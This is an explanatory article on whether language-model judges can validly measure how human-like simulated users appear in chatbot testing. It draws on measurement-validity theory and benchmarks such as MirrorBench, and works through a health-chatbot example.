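# Can a Language Model Judge Whether Simulated Behavior Looks Human?

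## What human-likeness judges are and why their validity matters

A behavioral simulation uses a language model to play a person. A developer writes the model a short brief (for example, a 58-year-old with a new blood-pressure prescription, typing in a hurry), connects it to a chatbot and lets the two exchange messages until one side stops. The model that plays the person is the *simulator*. The chatbot is the *agent under test*, because the developer wants to learn about its quality or safety. The record of the exchange is the *transcript*.

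The developer also needs to know whether the simulated user was any good, and many developers ask another language model how human the user looks in the transcript. A large language model prompted to score or compare transcripts is an *LLM judge*. Its output is usually a number, which people treat as a measurement. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether that number measures human-likeness or something else.

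### Who simulates people, and why a model scores the result

Chatbot developers routinely simulate users. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated users, lists the main uses: checking that an update has not broken an assistant, testing how it uses tools, generating training conversations, and running stress tests that are infeasible with human participants. Safety testing relies heavily on these stress tests because testers cannot, for example, recruit someone in the middle of an overdose to see how a chatbot responds.

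Companies also simulate their customers. According to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026), the pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile, the startup that sells the service, was valued at $2 billion in July 2026. By its own figures, the simulations are 85–99% accurate.

A third use is in social science, where models stand in for survey respondents and experimental subjects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. In one, researchers give a model a set of background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, and ask how such a person would respond. In the other, they give it one individual's past survey answers and interview transcripts to make a "digital twin". *AI agents aren't ready to replace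 humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they modeled.

For all of these users, checking realism with human raters is slow and expensive. If three people each spend five minutes on every one of 1,000 transcripts, the work takes 250 hours and costs $3,750 at $15 an hour, not counting the cost of training raters and screening out careless ones. A team can afford that once, but if it changes its simulator's instructions every week, it would have to pay that every week. A judge model can rate the whole set again in an afternoon.

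### Where an error can enter

The path from a simulated person to a decision runs like this:

simulator ↔ agent under test → transcript → judge → score → conclusion

Something can go wrong at every point, and the judge can catch only the errors that leave a trace in the text.

Most user simulators are assistant models instructed to act as a user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models keep cooperating until they reach the goal, whereas real users get confused, lose trust and leave. This can make the agent under test look better than it is. The error also spreads through the conversation, because a tidy question from the simulator gets a tidy reply from the agent, which makes the simulator's next question easier to ask.

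The transcript records only what the person typed. A real patient may stop for an hour, look the drug up elsewhere or hand the phone to a relative. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping the Dialogue* that people also tend to leave without telling the assistant why. The last message can therefore be the same whether the user was satisfied or gave up in disgust.

The judge may then give different verdicts on different runs, or respond to the wrong features of the text. The score also depends on how the developer converts verdicts into a number. If the judge rates transcripts from 1 to 5 and the developer counts 4 and above as "human-like", lowering the cut-off to 3 can raise the reported percentage even though no transcript has changed.

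The step from score to conclusion is the easiest to overlook, because the score is about the simulated user and the conclusion is about the chatbot. Hathidara and colleagues note that most LLM judges evaluate the assistant's output. A human-likeness judge instead evaluates the user's lines, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the chatbot's advice was good. That needs a separate evaluation.

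### Reliable and wrong

A bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy can still show the same number each time a person steps on it. Such a scale is highly reliable in the sense used by the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, where *reliability* means the consistency of measurements when someone repeats the procedure. But every reading is wrong, and repeating the measurement won't reveal the error. Detecting it requires a second scale that one already has reason to trust.

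*Validity* is how far evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a particular thing and using it for a particular purpose. An instrument can therefore be valid for one purpose but not another. A scale that always reads four kilograms too high can still show whether a diet is working, because the error cancels out when comparing one week with the next, but it would mislead a nurse who doses a drug by body weight. Similarly, an LLM judge's scores might be good enough to tell which of two simulators is more realistic but useless for stating what share of simulated users pass for real.

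Measuring the wrong quality is a worse failure than a constant offset. If a gym used the scale to measure fitness, the readings would be stable and would even correlate with fitness in some groups, but subtracting a constant would not turn them into measurements of fitness. Fitness is a *construct*, a quality one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, and so is human-likeness. A judge that responds to short messages in lower case would give the same verdict on every run, but it would be measuring brevity and sloppy typing. A developer could then raise the human-likeness score by telling the simulator to write that way.

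In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain that random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity. They argue that research on LLM judges has mostly examined random error, by repeating an evaluation or slightly rewording the prompt, while adoption has outpaced any serious check on validity. Their position paper relies on a qualitative review of well-known work, so it does not show how large the systematic errors are. The focus on random error is understandable, because researchers can test reliability with only the judge and some computing time. To test validity, they also need something outside the judge to compare it with, which for human-likeness means real people.

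### How the judges came about

The current practice of scoring language-model characters for believability dates to the spring of 2023, when *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) populated a small simulated town with 25 characters. A language model drove each character, using a memory of past events, general lessons drawn from them, and plans for the day. One hundred paid human evaluators each watched a replay of one character's life, then ranked five sets of interview answers from most to least believable. The full system wrote one set, three versions with parts of the memory switched off each wrote another, and a human crowdworker who had studied the same replay wrote the fifth in character.

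The full system had the highest rating, 29.89 on a scale that generalizes the Elo system from chess. The human crowdworkers came fourth of five, at 22.95. The version with no memory at all came last, at 21.21, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

People ranked text written by people below text from a model, on a question that sounds like "which of these seems most real?" That should worry anyone who uses believability as a stand-in for human-likeness. The result does not show that the model is better than people at behaving like a human, because the crowdworkers were playing a stranger. Park and colleagues meant them as a check on basic competence and did not claim that they represented the best a person could do.

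Two months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made it normal to replace human evaluators with a language model. The researchers called human evaluation the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly", so they had GPT-4 read two chatbots' answers to the same question and pick the better one. They compared its choices with about 3,000 votes from experts and another 3,000 from the public, and found agreement above 80%, the same level as between humans. They also reported several biases, including a tendency to favor whichever answer came first. The 80% figure became better known than the biases, and there are now thousands of papers on LLM judges.

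*Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) was an early paper to combine the two lines of work. It gave GPT-4 a character's schedule for the day (waking up, breakfast, the commute to a café) and asked it to decide whether an AI or a real human had produced the schedule, and to rate it from 1 (most like an AI) to 5 (most like a human). Human-likeness judges still take essentially this form, although current benchmarks of simulated users rely on more elaborate verdicts.

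### Why "does this look human?" is a different question

The 80% agreement was about which answer people prefer, and it does not carry over to human-likeness. Zheng and colleagues originally argued that models such as GPT-4 are suited to judging because their developers often train them on human preferences between answers. A model trained on thousands of these preferences should be able to recognize a good answer. But nobody collected them to teach a model how people write, such as what a tired person types late at night.

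Training a model to be a good assistant may even make it a worse judge of human-likeness. Naous and colleagues observe that developers optimize assistants for exhaustive, well-structured responses without ambiguity or grammatical errors, while real users phrase things in their own odd ways, put in partial effort and fix what they wrote as they go. They found that better assistants can be worse at simulating users. The larger GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures of user-like behavior. That comparison covers only a few models, all now old, and it concerns playing a user, which is a different skill from recognizing one. Still, it suggests that assuming a stronger assistant is a better judge of how users behave is risky.

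An example from Jeong and colleagues shows how much the two standards differ. They had a language model write a request for help with flat-pack furniture, without telling it to sound like a user. The model wrote a long, complete sentence asking for help "reviewing the instruction manual, organizing all the parts and tools", among other things. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activations in a direction they had associated with the user's role, and it wrote: "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture." Over 100 such tasks, the shift raised the average user-likeness score from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. An LLM judge produced those scores by rating how brief and informal each message was and how gradually it gave information. A judge looking for clearer and more thorough text would probably have preferred the first version.

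*SOTOPIA* (2023) also gives direct evidence that the same judge can do well on one question and poorly on the other. It tests models and people in social situations such as haggling over a price, and GPT-4 and human raters scored the same episodes on seven qualities. On whether a character had achieved its goal, GPT-4's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.71 when a model played the character and 0.78 when a person did. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement in ordering and spacing, and 0 would be none.) On believability, the correlation was only 0.45 when a model played the character and 0.27 when a person did.

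Some of that weakness may be an artifact. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 gave people an average of about 9.1 out of 10 for believability, and scores crowded near the top leave little variation to correlate. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well do better. The high scores are still informative, because in those same scenarios people used 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 used 45.5, a difference obvious at a glance, yet GPT-4 scored 9.25 for believability, slightly above people. Human raters showed a similar trend, so the result was not simply a flaw in GPT-4's judging. *SOTOPIA* defined believability as behaving naturally and staying true to the character's profile, and a long-winded speaker can do both.

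### A thousand simulated patients

A developer has good reason to test a chatbot that gives health advice before people use it. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported a test of five well-known chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". Suppose the developer runs 1,000 conversations with simulated users, each with its own age, complaint and temperament. An LLM judge reads every transcript and marks 60% of the users as human-like. What can the developer conclude from this result?

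Sampling error is the smallest problem with the 60% figure. If the 1,000 transcripts are independent, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000, or about 1.5 percentage points. A new batch of simulated users, with the same simulator and judge, would very likely score within a few points of 60%. Running 100,000 conversations would reduce the sampling error to almost nothing, but it would not reduce any systematic error.

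The developer can't interpret the 60% without knowing how often the same judge marks real patients as human-like. Suppose the judge read 1,000 transcripts from real patients and marked 62% of them as human-like. The simulated patients would be almost level with real ones by this judge's standard, although the judge might simply be unable to tell the two apart. If it marked 95% of the real patients as human-like, the simulator would have a serious problem. If it marked 30%, the simulated patients would look more human than the real ones, as the characters in the simulated town did.

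Even with a judge that recognized real patients perfectly, the developer would not yet know whether the chatbot is safe. Say the chatbot gave dangerous advice in 20 of the 1,000 conversations, 3 of them with the 600 users judged human-like and 17 with the other 400. If the developer excluded the 400 as unrealistic, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 0.5%. But if the judge tends to mark calm, coherent users as human-like, the lower rate would leave out most of the frightened and rambling users.

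## Deciding what "human-like" is supposed to mean

In the health chatbot example, the judge marked 60% of the simulated patients as human-like. Nobody can check that figure until the developer says what "human-like" means. It could mean that a reader would take each patient for a person, or that the 1,000 patients together resemble the people who will use the chatbot. A simulator can produce patients who each seem real but who, as a group, don't resemble those users.

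Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science that distinguishes four things. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, including the observable signs to look for. The *instrument* is the procedure for finding those signs, which here consists of the judge, its instructions, and the rule that turns its verdicts into a percentage. The *measurements* are the numbers the instrument produces.

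Writing the definition of "human-like" separately from the judging procedure lets people who would never read a prompt dispute it. A nurse can point out that real patients forget to mention their other medicines, so a "human-like" simulated patient should too. She will probably never see the definition if it appears only in the judge's instructions.

### Five meanings of one word

Researchers and developers use "human-like" for at least five different things:

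- *Perceived human-likeness*: people who read the transcript take the simulated user for a person, which is what Turing tests measure.
- *Indistinguishability*: no reader or procedure can tell the simulated user's lines from a real user's more often than chance.
- *Population match*: the simulated users as a set show the same mix of requests, moods, mistakes and so on as the real users.
- *Individual match*: a simulated user does what one particular person would do.
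- *Outcome match*: the agent under test fares the same with simulated users as with real ones.

Every simulated conversation can look human even when the simulated population doesn't resemble real patients. Suppose a real patient once typed "can i take ibuprofen with lisinopril" (lisinopril is a blood-pressure drug), and a simulator sends this message in all 1,000 conversations and then leaves. A judge that reads one transcript at a time should pass every one of them, because a person wrote those words. But the simulated population is one person with one question, so the chatbot's failure rate might be near 0% or near 100%, depending on how it handles that pair of drugs. Neither figure would help the developer predict what happens with other patients.

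Whether this simulator is distinguishable from real patients depends on what the judge already knows. A judge that reads each transcript in isolation can't tell them apart, but one that knows the simulator repeats a single message can label that message "simulated" and everything else "real". Given 1,000 simulated transcripts and 1,000 real ones, each real one with a different message, it would make one mistake, on the patient who first typed the repeated message. If the simulated and real populations matched completely, even a judge that knew everything about the simulator could not beat chance. But a simulator can fool a judge that reads each transcript in isolation and still produce a badly skewed population. LLM judges usually read transcripts this way, so averaging their verdicts over 1,000 transcripts does not produce evidence about the population.

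Simulated people can match a population perfectly without matching the individuals they represent. If we built a digital twin of each of 1,000 real patients and assigned the patients' real messages to the twins at random, the messages as a set would be exactly right, but almost every twin would have somebody else's words. That wouldn't matter to a developer who wants a realistic crowd to test a chatbot on, but it would make the twins useless to a researcher who wants to know whether one particular patient will stop taking her pills. A twin could also predict all of that patient's decisions correctly but explain them in polished paragraphs that no reader would take for hers.

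Outcome match can be a coincidence. Suppose real patients get dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, mostly because they leave out the other drugs they take. The simulated patients list every drug, but they also get dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, because their questions are so long that the chatbot loses track. A developer who fixes the failure found in the simulation will leave the real patients' problem in place. So outcome match should mean the same kinds of failure at the same rates.

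Behavior can be perceived as human-like without being indistinguishable from human behavior. In *SOTOPIA*, GPT-4 matched people's believability scores, but it was so wordy that counting words could have told the two apart.

A judge that sees one transcript at a time can therefore give evidence about perceived human-likeness and indistinguishability. To assess an individual match, it would also need records of the person. To assess a population match, it would need to compare two sets of transcripts. For an outcome match, someone has to observe how the agent performs with real users.

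### Comparing populations instead of single transcripts

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents realsim, a framework for this comparison. The paper argues that scoring transcripts one at a time gives a coarse signal ("realistic" or "not realistic") and misses patterns that only show up across many conversations.

The study used 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, taken from two public collections. They cover 16 domains, including cybersecurity, mental health and songwriting, and in each one a person works on a single task for at least four turns. A language model summarized each task in under 20 words, such as "create a resume for an accounts assistant position". A simulator then attempted the same task with an assistant, so that real and simulated users had the same goals.

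Liu and colleagues compare the two sets on eight dimensions. Two cover what the user is doing: the intent behind each message and the feedback the user gives the chatbot. Three cover the user's state, namely emotion, knowledge and "identity" (personal details such as age, illnesses or family). The last three cover the text's length, its readability and vocabulary, and its errors.

For dimensions with categories, such as feedback, the comparison uses *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares. If 80% of real messages contained no feedback and 20% contained praise, while simulated messages were split evenly between the two, the distance would be (30 + 30) / 2 = 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. For counts, such as the number of words, the comparison uses *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average change in the simulated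 values that would make their distribution match the real one.

They tested seven simulators. One was UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages. The others were three assistant models, each with either a generic persona ("a human user") or a persona tailored to the task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes". Five of the seven give a fair picture of the range:

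| User | Words per conversation | Error rate | Feedback distance | Emotion distance | Identity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 9.17 | – | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.77 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 2.06 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.91 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored | 2,102 | 6.52 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, tailored | 412 | 1.98 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 89.0 |

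GPT-5.2 with a tailored persona came closest to real people on emotion but was furthest from them on personal details and length. A single human-likeness score would have hidden this difference. For all three assistant models, adding a persona tailored to the task made the disclosure of personal details less realistic. Presumably a model told it is a newly diagnosed diabetic mentions the diagnosis, while a real diabetic often just asks the question.

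Averages can mislead too. GPT-5.2 with a tailored persona averaged 7.01 turns per conversation, exactly the real average, but the distance between the two distributions was still 1.23 turns. Some of the differences also come from the set-up. Every simulator had to continue for at least four turns and stop after ten. The researchers also followed the recommended settings for UserLM and rejected any of its messages longer than 25 words, which partly explains why its messages were short.

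Liu and colleagues find that simulated users praise more, explain more and mostly make fewer mistakes than real users. They conclude that simulated users are easier to talk to, so a chatbot tested on them will probably look better than it is. That inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how the chatbot performed with each group, so their evidence covers population match and not outcome match.

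UserLM has an advantage because its training data included one of the two collections that the real conversations came from. The real users had talked to older chatbots, so some of the extra praise from simulated users may reflect a better assistant. Matching each dimension separately would not guarantee the right combinations. A simulator could produce the right numbers of frightened patients and well-informed patients, but make all the frightened ones well-informed.

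A language model also labeled four of the eight dimensions. Liu and colleagues checked three of the four by hand on 90 conversations. The model found 88% of the intents, and 77% of the intents it reported were right. For personal details, it made 21 errors in 540 labels. Explicit criticism of the chatbot was so rare, with 15 predicted cases, that the check provides little evidence of how well the model labels it. Realsim still uses model judges, but for narrower questions. Anyone can tell by reading a message whether it mentions a family member, but not whether it "seems human".

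Larger comparisons had similar results. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) paired 100,000 simulated conversations with their human counterparts and found fairly low alignment in style and in how the conversations developed. The models were better at imitating people who already write like a language model. If that holds for patients, the simulated set will represent least well the people who ramble, panic or leave things out, and the health chatbot most needs to be tested on those patients. The gap also appears outside chat. *A Computational Framework for Evaluating Human-likeness in LLMs' Open-ended Human Behaviors* applied a distribution-based comparison to online shopping, open-topic questions and movement around cities, and even the best model fell well short of real behavior.

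### What counts as evidence

Once a team has chosen a meaning, it needs reason to believe that the judge measures it. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases with no fully adequate *criterion*, an outside measure that everyone accepts as correct. Anxiety has no such criterion, whereas a prediction of typing speed can be checked by counting the words someone types.

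They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, if ambitious students sweat when they fail. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

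Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, required that a measure agree with other measures of the same trait (*convergent* validation) and not agree too closely with measures of different traits (*discriminant* validation). Checking both takes at least two traits and two methods, because every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it.

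In one of their examples, which uses data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty and other traits, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the word-association test. The children were probably rating how much they liked each other.

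An LLM judge can fail in the same way. Suppose the judge and a group of people both rate transcripts for human-likeness and fluency. If the judge's human-likeness scores correlate more strongly with its own fluency scores than with people's human-likeness ratings, they probably reflect a general impression of the text.

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between the most similar methods possible, and validity as agreement between the most different ones. Two language model judges trained on much the same text are similar methods, so their agreement is mainly evidence of reliability. Human raters are a more independent check, and a record of who wrote each transcript is more independent still.

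Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, drew on this tradition, including the work of the psychologist Samuel Messick, who made the consequences of using a score part of its validity. They divide construct validity into seven components and stress that it is always a matter of degree. Each component suggests a question about a human-likeness judge:

| Component | Question for the judge |
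|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to someone who reads a few high-scoring and low-scoring transcripts? |
| Content validity | Do the judge's instructions cover everything in the chosen definition, such as what users leave out and when they quit, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with a different, already trusted measure of the same meaning? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores follow length, spelling or politeness more closely than the chosen meaning would justify? |
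| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict facts the judge never saw, such as whether a person wrote the text? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out what researchers already have reason to believe, for example that a simulator trained on real users' messages beats an assistant told to act like a user? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when a developer acts on the scores? Which kinds of users disappear from the test, and do simulators drift toward whatever the judge rewards? |

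Whether a judge should separate real from simulated users perfectly depends on which meaning of "human-like" is chosen. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a test can match a known grouping too well. An intelligence question that correlated 0.95 with children's age would be suspect, because bright younger children should overlap with slower older ones. Similarly, some real people write like a chatbot, and a judge of perceived human-likeness should give them low scores. If it separates the two groups perfectly, it is picking up something other than what readers perceive. For a judge of indistinguishability, perfect separation is a useful finding, because it tells the developer that simulated users can still be distinguished from real ones.

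### What researchers check in practice

Most studies check only one of the seven components. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) searched eight leading journals for papers that used a language model to measure a social concept, such as whether a post is offensive, and found 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks. For 39 tasks, the researchers compared the model's output with other labels, usually human ones, which tests convergent validity. They reported no validation for 8 tasks and only one kind of evidence for 28 of the other 42.

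The definitions were less thorough than the validation. In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for what it should measure, and the prompt specified what to include and exclude in only 4. A prompt that asks whether a user "seems human" would also give the model only a short phrase. Desai and colleagues point out that human coders may share an understanding from their training or from meetings, whereas nobody knows how a model has interpreted a vague word.

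Only 3 of the tasks simulated survey respondents and the rest were mostly text labeling, so these figures don't describe human-likeness judges directly. But the papers passed peer review at top journals, and developers checking a simulator for internal use are probably no more careful.

Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed LLM judges and found the same reliance on correlation with human labels. They add that the labels often measure something other than what the judge is asked to score. Their example is SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries that researchers often use to show that a judge works. The original raters saw five summaries side by side and scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later study gave its judge no definition of fluency. Another wrote its own definition and used a scale from 1 to 3. A third kept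 the original definition but told the judge that the lowest score meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. All three studies reported how well their judge agreed with the original ratings.

Agreement also means little when both sides share a mistake. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Such tools would probably agree with one another because they use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and their agreement would obscure the difference between the two. Similarly, if raters and judges both take typos as the sign of a real person, they will wrongly agree that a simulator is human-like because it adds typos.

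### If the human ratings are unstable

A more radical objection is that human ratings may not be stable enough for a model to agree with. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two sets of human ratings, of the kind developers use to train chatbots, for cases where the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version at 0. Such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other.

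Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people who have no opinion on something will make one up if asked. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings are made up in this way, and they extend the argument to LLM judges. If raters invent their answers on the spot, a judge's agreement with them means very little.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' errors lean in one direction, so the usual defense of averaging, that random errors cancel out over enough raters, doesn't apply. In the harmfulness data, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is good evidence that a simple average hides a difference between the two groups, but it doesn't establish that the consistent raters were right. Someone who gives everything 100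 is perfectly consistent, and raters who stay near the top of the scale have little room to vary. These were also ratings of chatbot replies and of harm, so judgments of human-likeness may not vary by the same amount.

Cronbach and Meehl had a better reply seventy years earlier. An unreliable criterion can be good enough to start with, as touch was for judging temperature. People first took the mercury thermometer seriously because it roughly agreed with touch. They then found that it was more consistent, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading every time. Eventually they trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed.

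People came to trust the thermometer because of melting points, gas pressure and eventually a theory of heat, not because it agreed ever more closely with their sense of touch. A judge that has only been compared with human ratings has not yet had this kind of independent check. Human-likeness allows one, because the developer knows which transcripts came from real people, whatever raters think. This makes indistinguishability easier to validate than helpfulness or harm. Population match can be checked in a similar way, against features that anyone can count.

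Perceived human-likeness has no outside standard to check ratings against, because it is defined by what readers think. Variation in the ratings is also less of a problem. If half of all readers take a simulated patient for a person, then 50% is the correct answer. The bigger risk is that readers interpret the question differently. One may take "human-like" to mean warm, and another, careless with spelling. Each could rate consistently, so repeating the ratings would not reveal the problem. The team has to define the term and ask raters how they understood it.

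### A specification to fill in before scoring

Before running the judge, a team can settle most of this by writing one page that defines "human-like", names the population it refers to, and describes how the team samples from that population. Wallach and colleagues note that a measurement's meaning depends partly on the population and the sampling.

For the health chatbot, the decision depends on how often real patients would get dangerous advice, which calls for an outcome match that the developer can't establish in advance. Suppose the developer can run a pilot with 300 real patients, with a nurse checking every answer before the patient sees it. At a failure rate of 2%, the pilot would produce only about six dangerous answers, too few to compare kinds of failure. But 300 conversations are enough for a first comparison of how real and simulated patients behave, so the developer uses a population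 match as the best available substitute.

| Item | Entry for the health chatbot |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let patients use the chatbot without a nurse checking its answers |
| Meaning of "human-like" | Population match, as a stand-in for outcome match |
| Real population | Adults asking about their own symptoms or medicines, including people in distress |
| Real sample | 300 pilot conversations, drawn at random within each type of complaint; patients who quit after one message stay in |
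| Observable signs | What patients ask, leave out and misunderstand; fear or anger; message length; when they quit |
| What the judge scores | Whether one patient's lines could pass for a real patient's, with pilot transcripts mixed in unlabeled |
| What needs another measure | The mix of patients (compare the two sets sign by sign) and the safety of the advice (clinicians grade it) |
| What should not raise the score by itself | Typos, lower case, short messages |
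| What would count against the judge | It passes real and simulated patients equally often, although simple counts of the observable signs separate them |
| What nobody may do with the score | Drop low-scoring patients before counting dangerous answers |

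## Choosing the form of the verdict

After filling in this specification, a team still has to choose the form of the judge's answer. The judge could rate how similar a simulated patient is to a particular real one, pick the more human of two patients, or give a yes-or-no answer on whether a patient seems human. MirrorBench, Hathidara and colleagues' benchmark of simulated users, uses all three forms on the same conversations, so its results show how much the choice matters.

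### How MirrorBench produces its transcripts

The benchmark starts with about 200 real conversations from each of four public collections. ChatbotArena and OASST1 contain general requests to chatbots, such as requests for help with coding and writing. ClariQ and QULAC contain vague search queries, which the assistant tries to clarify by asking the user questions.

A language model summarizes each conversation in two to four sentences, covering what the user wanted and how they wrote. The simulator gets only this summary and talks to an assistant model for as many turns as the real user did. The assistant model gets the whole real conversation, with instructions to reply much as the original assistant did.

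This keeps the simulated conversation close to the real one, but the simulator never chooses when to leave, so a judge can't assess whether it would leave at a realistic point. The assistant's replies can also reveal what the real user said, which probably makes the simulated user look more like the real one than it would in an open conversation.

Hathidara and colleagues tested six simulators: three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and USP, a smaller model trained to simulate users. Unless stated otherwise, Claude 4 Sonnet was the judge and GPT-4o was the assistant. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the exact scores matter less than how they change with the form of the verdict.

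### Three forms of verdict

| Form | What the judge reads | What it returns | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTEval | The real and the simulated conversation, labeled | A similarity score from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise Indistinguishability | The same two conversations, unlabeled and in random order | A, B or tie | 3 |
| Rubric-and-Reason | The simulated conversation and a short rubric | Yes or no | 2 |

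In all three, the researchers tell the judge to consider only the user's messages. The judge gives one verdict on the whole conversation, so a low score doesn't show which message didn't seem human. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a later paper that reuses the benchmark, also describes a single verdict on the whole conversation.

GTEval averages the judge's similarity scores J over c repeats:

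GTEval score = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_c) / c

With one repeat, this is the number the judge returned. GTEval comes closest to measuring an individual match, though only in style and tone. It can detect a simulator that writes three polite paragraphs where the real user typed six words. But a low score doesn't show that the simulator seems artificial, because two real patients with the same question can write very differently.

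The researchers also tell the judge to return 0 if it can't make the comparison safely. This hardly matters for coding questions, but in a stress test with a simulated overdose, the judge's refusal would be averaged in as if the simulated user were completely unrealistic.

For the pairwise form, the score is a win rate:

win rate = (times the judge picks the simulated user + 0.5 × ties) / c

Hathidara and colleagues average this over all conversations and subtract 0.5, so a positive result means that the judge tends to pick the simulated user as the more human one. The judge doesn't need a stable standard for what counts as 0.7 on a scale. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, points out that absolute scores can drift across prompts, subject areas and versions of the judge, whereas a win rate directly measures how often one option would beat the other. However, the win rate ignores the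 size of the difference, so a simulator that always loses narrowly has the same win rate of 0 as one that writes gibberish.

A simulator that nobody can distinguish from real users should have a win rate close to 50%, so a higher win rate is not always better. In one experiment on ClariQ, simulated users had a win rate of 84%. The judge could tell real and simulated users apart, but it usually mistook the simulated users for the real ones. Reversing its verdicts would make them correct about 84% of the time.

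The rubric form needs no real conversation:

rubric score = number of "yes" verdicts / c

Rubric scoring is the only one of the three forms that a developer can use for situations with no real transcript. But the result depends heavily on the rubric, which in MirrorBench has three criteria: concise, user-like language; nothing scripted or artificial; and a user-like tone. The first criterion rewards short messages, so a real patient who rambles out of fear would fail it. MirrorBench tells its pairwise judge to ignore length. If both judges follow their instructions, a developer can therefore raise the rubric score by shortening the simulator's messages, without raising the win rate.

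None of the three forms measures a population match, because each verdict covers only one simulated conversation.

### When the forms disagree

Hathidara and colleagues report that the three forms agree on the order of the simulators, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet ahead, GPT-4o generally behind them, and GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B trailing. However, scores from another experiment in the same paper show a disagreement about GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet:

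| Collection and form | GPT-4o as simulator | Claude 4 Sonnet as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| ChatbotArena, GTEval | 0.554 | 0.446 |
| ChatbotArena, win rate | 0.499 | 0.652 |
| ClariQ, GTEval | 0.228 | 0.213 |
| ClariQ, win rate | 0.419 | 0.620 |

GPT-4o resembled the particular user more closely (only slightly so on ClariQ), while Claude 4 Sonnet seemed more human. A developer who asks which simulator is "more human-like" therefore needs to know which of these two qualities matters.

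The same experiment varied how much the simulator knew about the user's goal. When the researchers replaced the full summary with a topic of three to eight words, Claude 4 Sonnet's win rate on ClariQ rose from 0.620 to 0.838, but its GTEval score fell from 0.213 to 0.189. Hathidara and colleagues explain that the simulator can write fluent, human-sounding messages from a short topic, but it drifts from what the real user wanted. A developer who looked only at the win rate would conclude that shorter descriptions of the goal are better. With no goal, the win rate on ClariQ fell to 0 for both simulators.

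MirrorBench also measures vocabulary without a judge. MATTR is the average share of distinct words in a short window that moves through the text. HD-D estimates how varied the words in a random sample of fixed size would be, and Yule's K rises when a text repeats words. MirrorBench reports each result as its distance from the average of real users, in standard deviations, so 0 is the best score and a simulator can score too high or too low.

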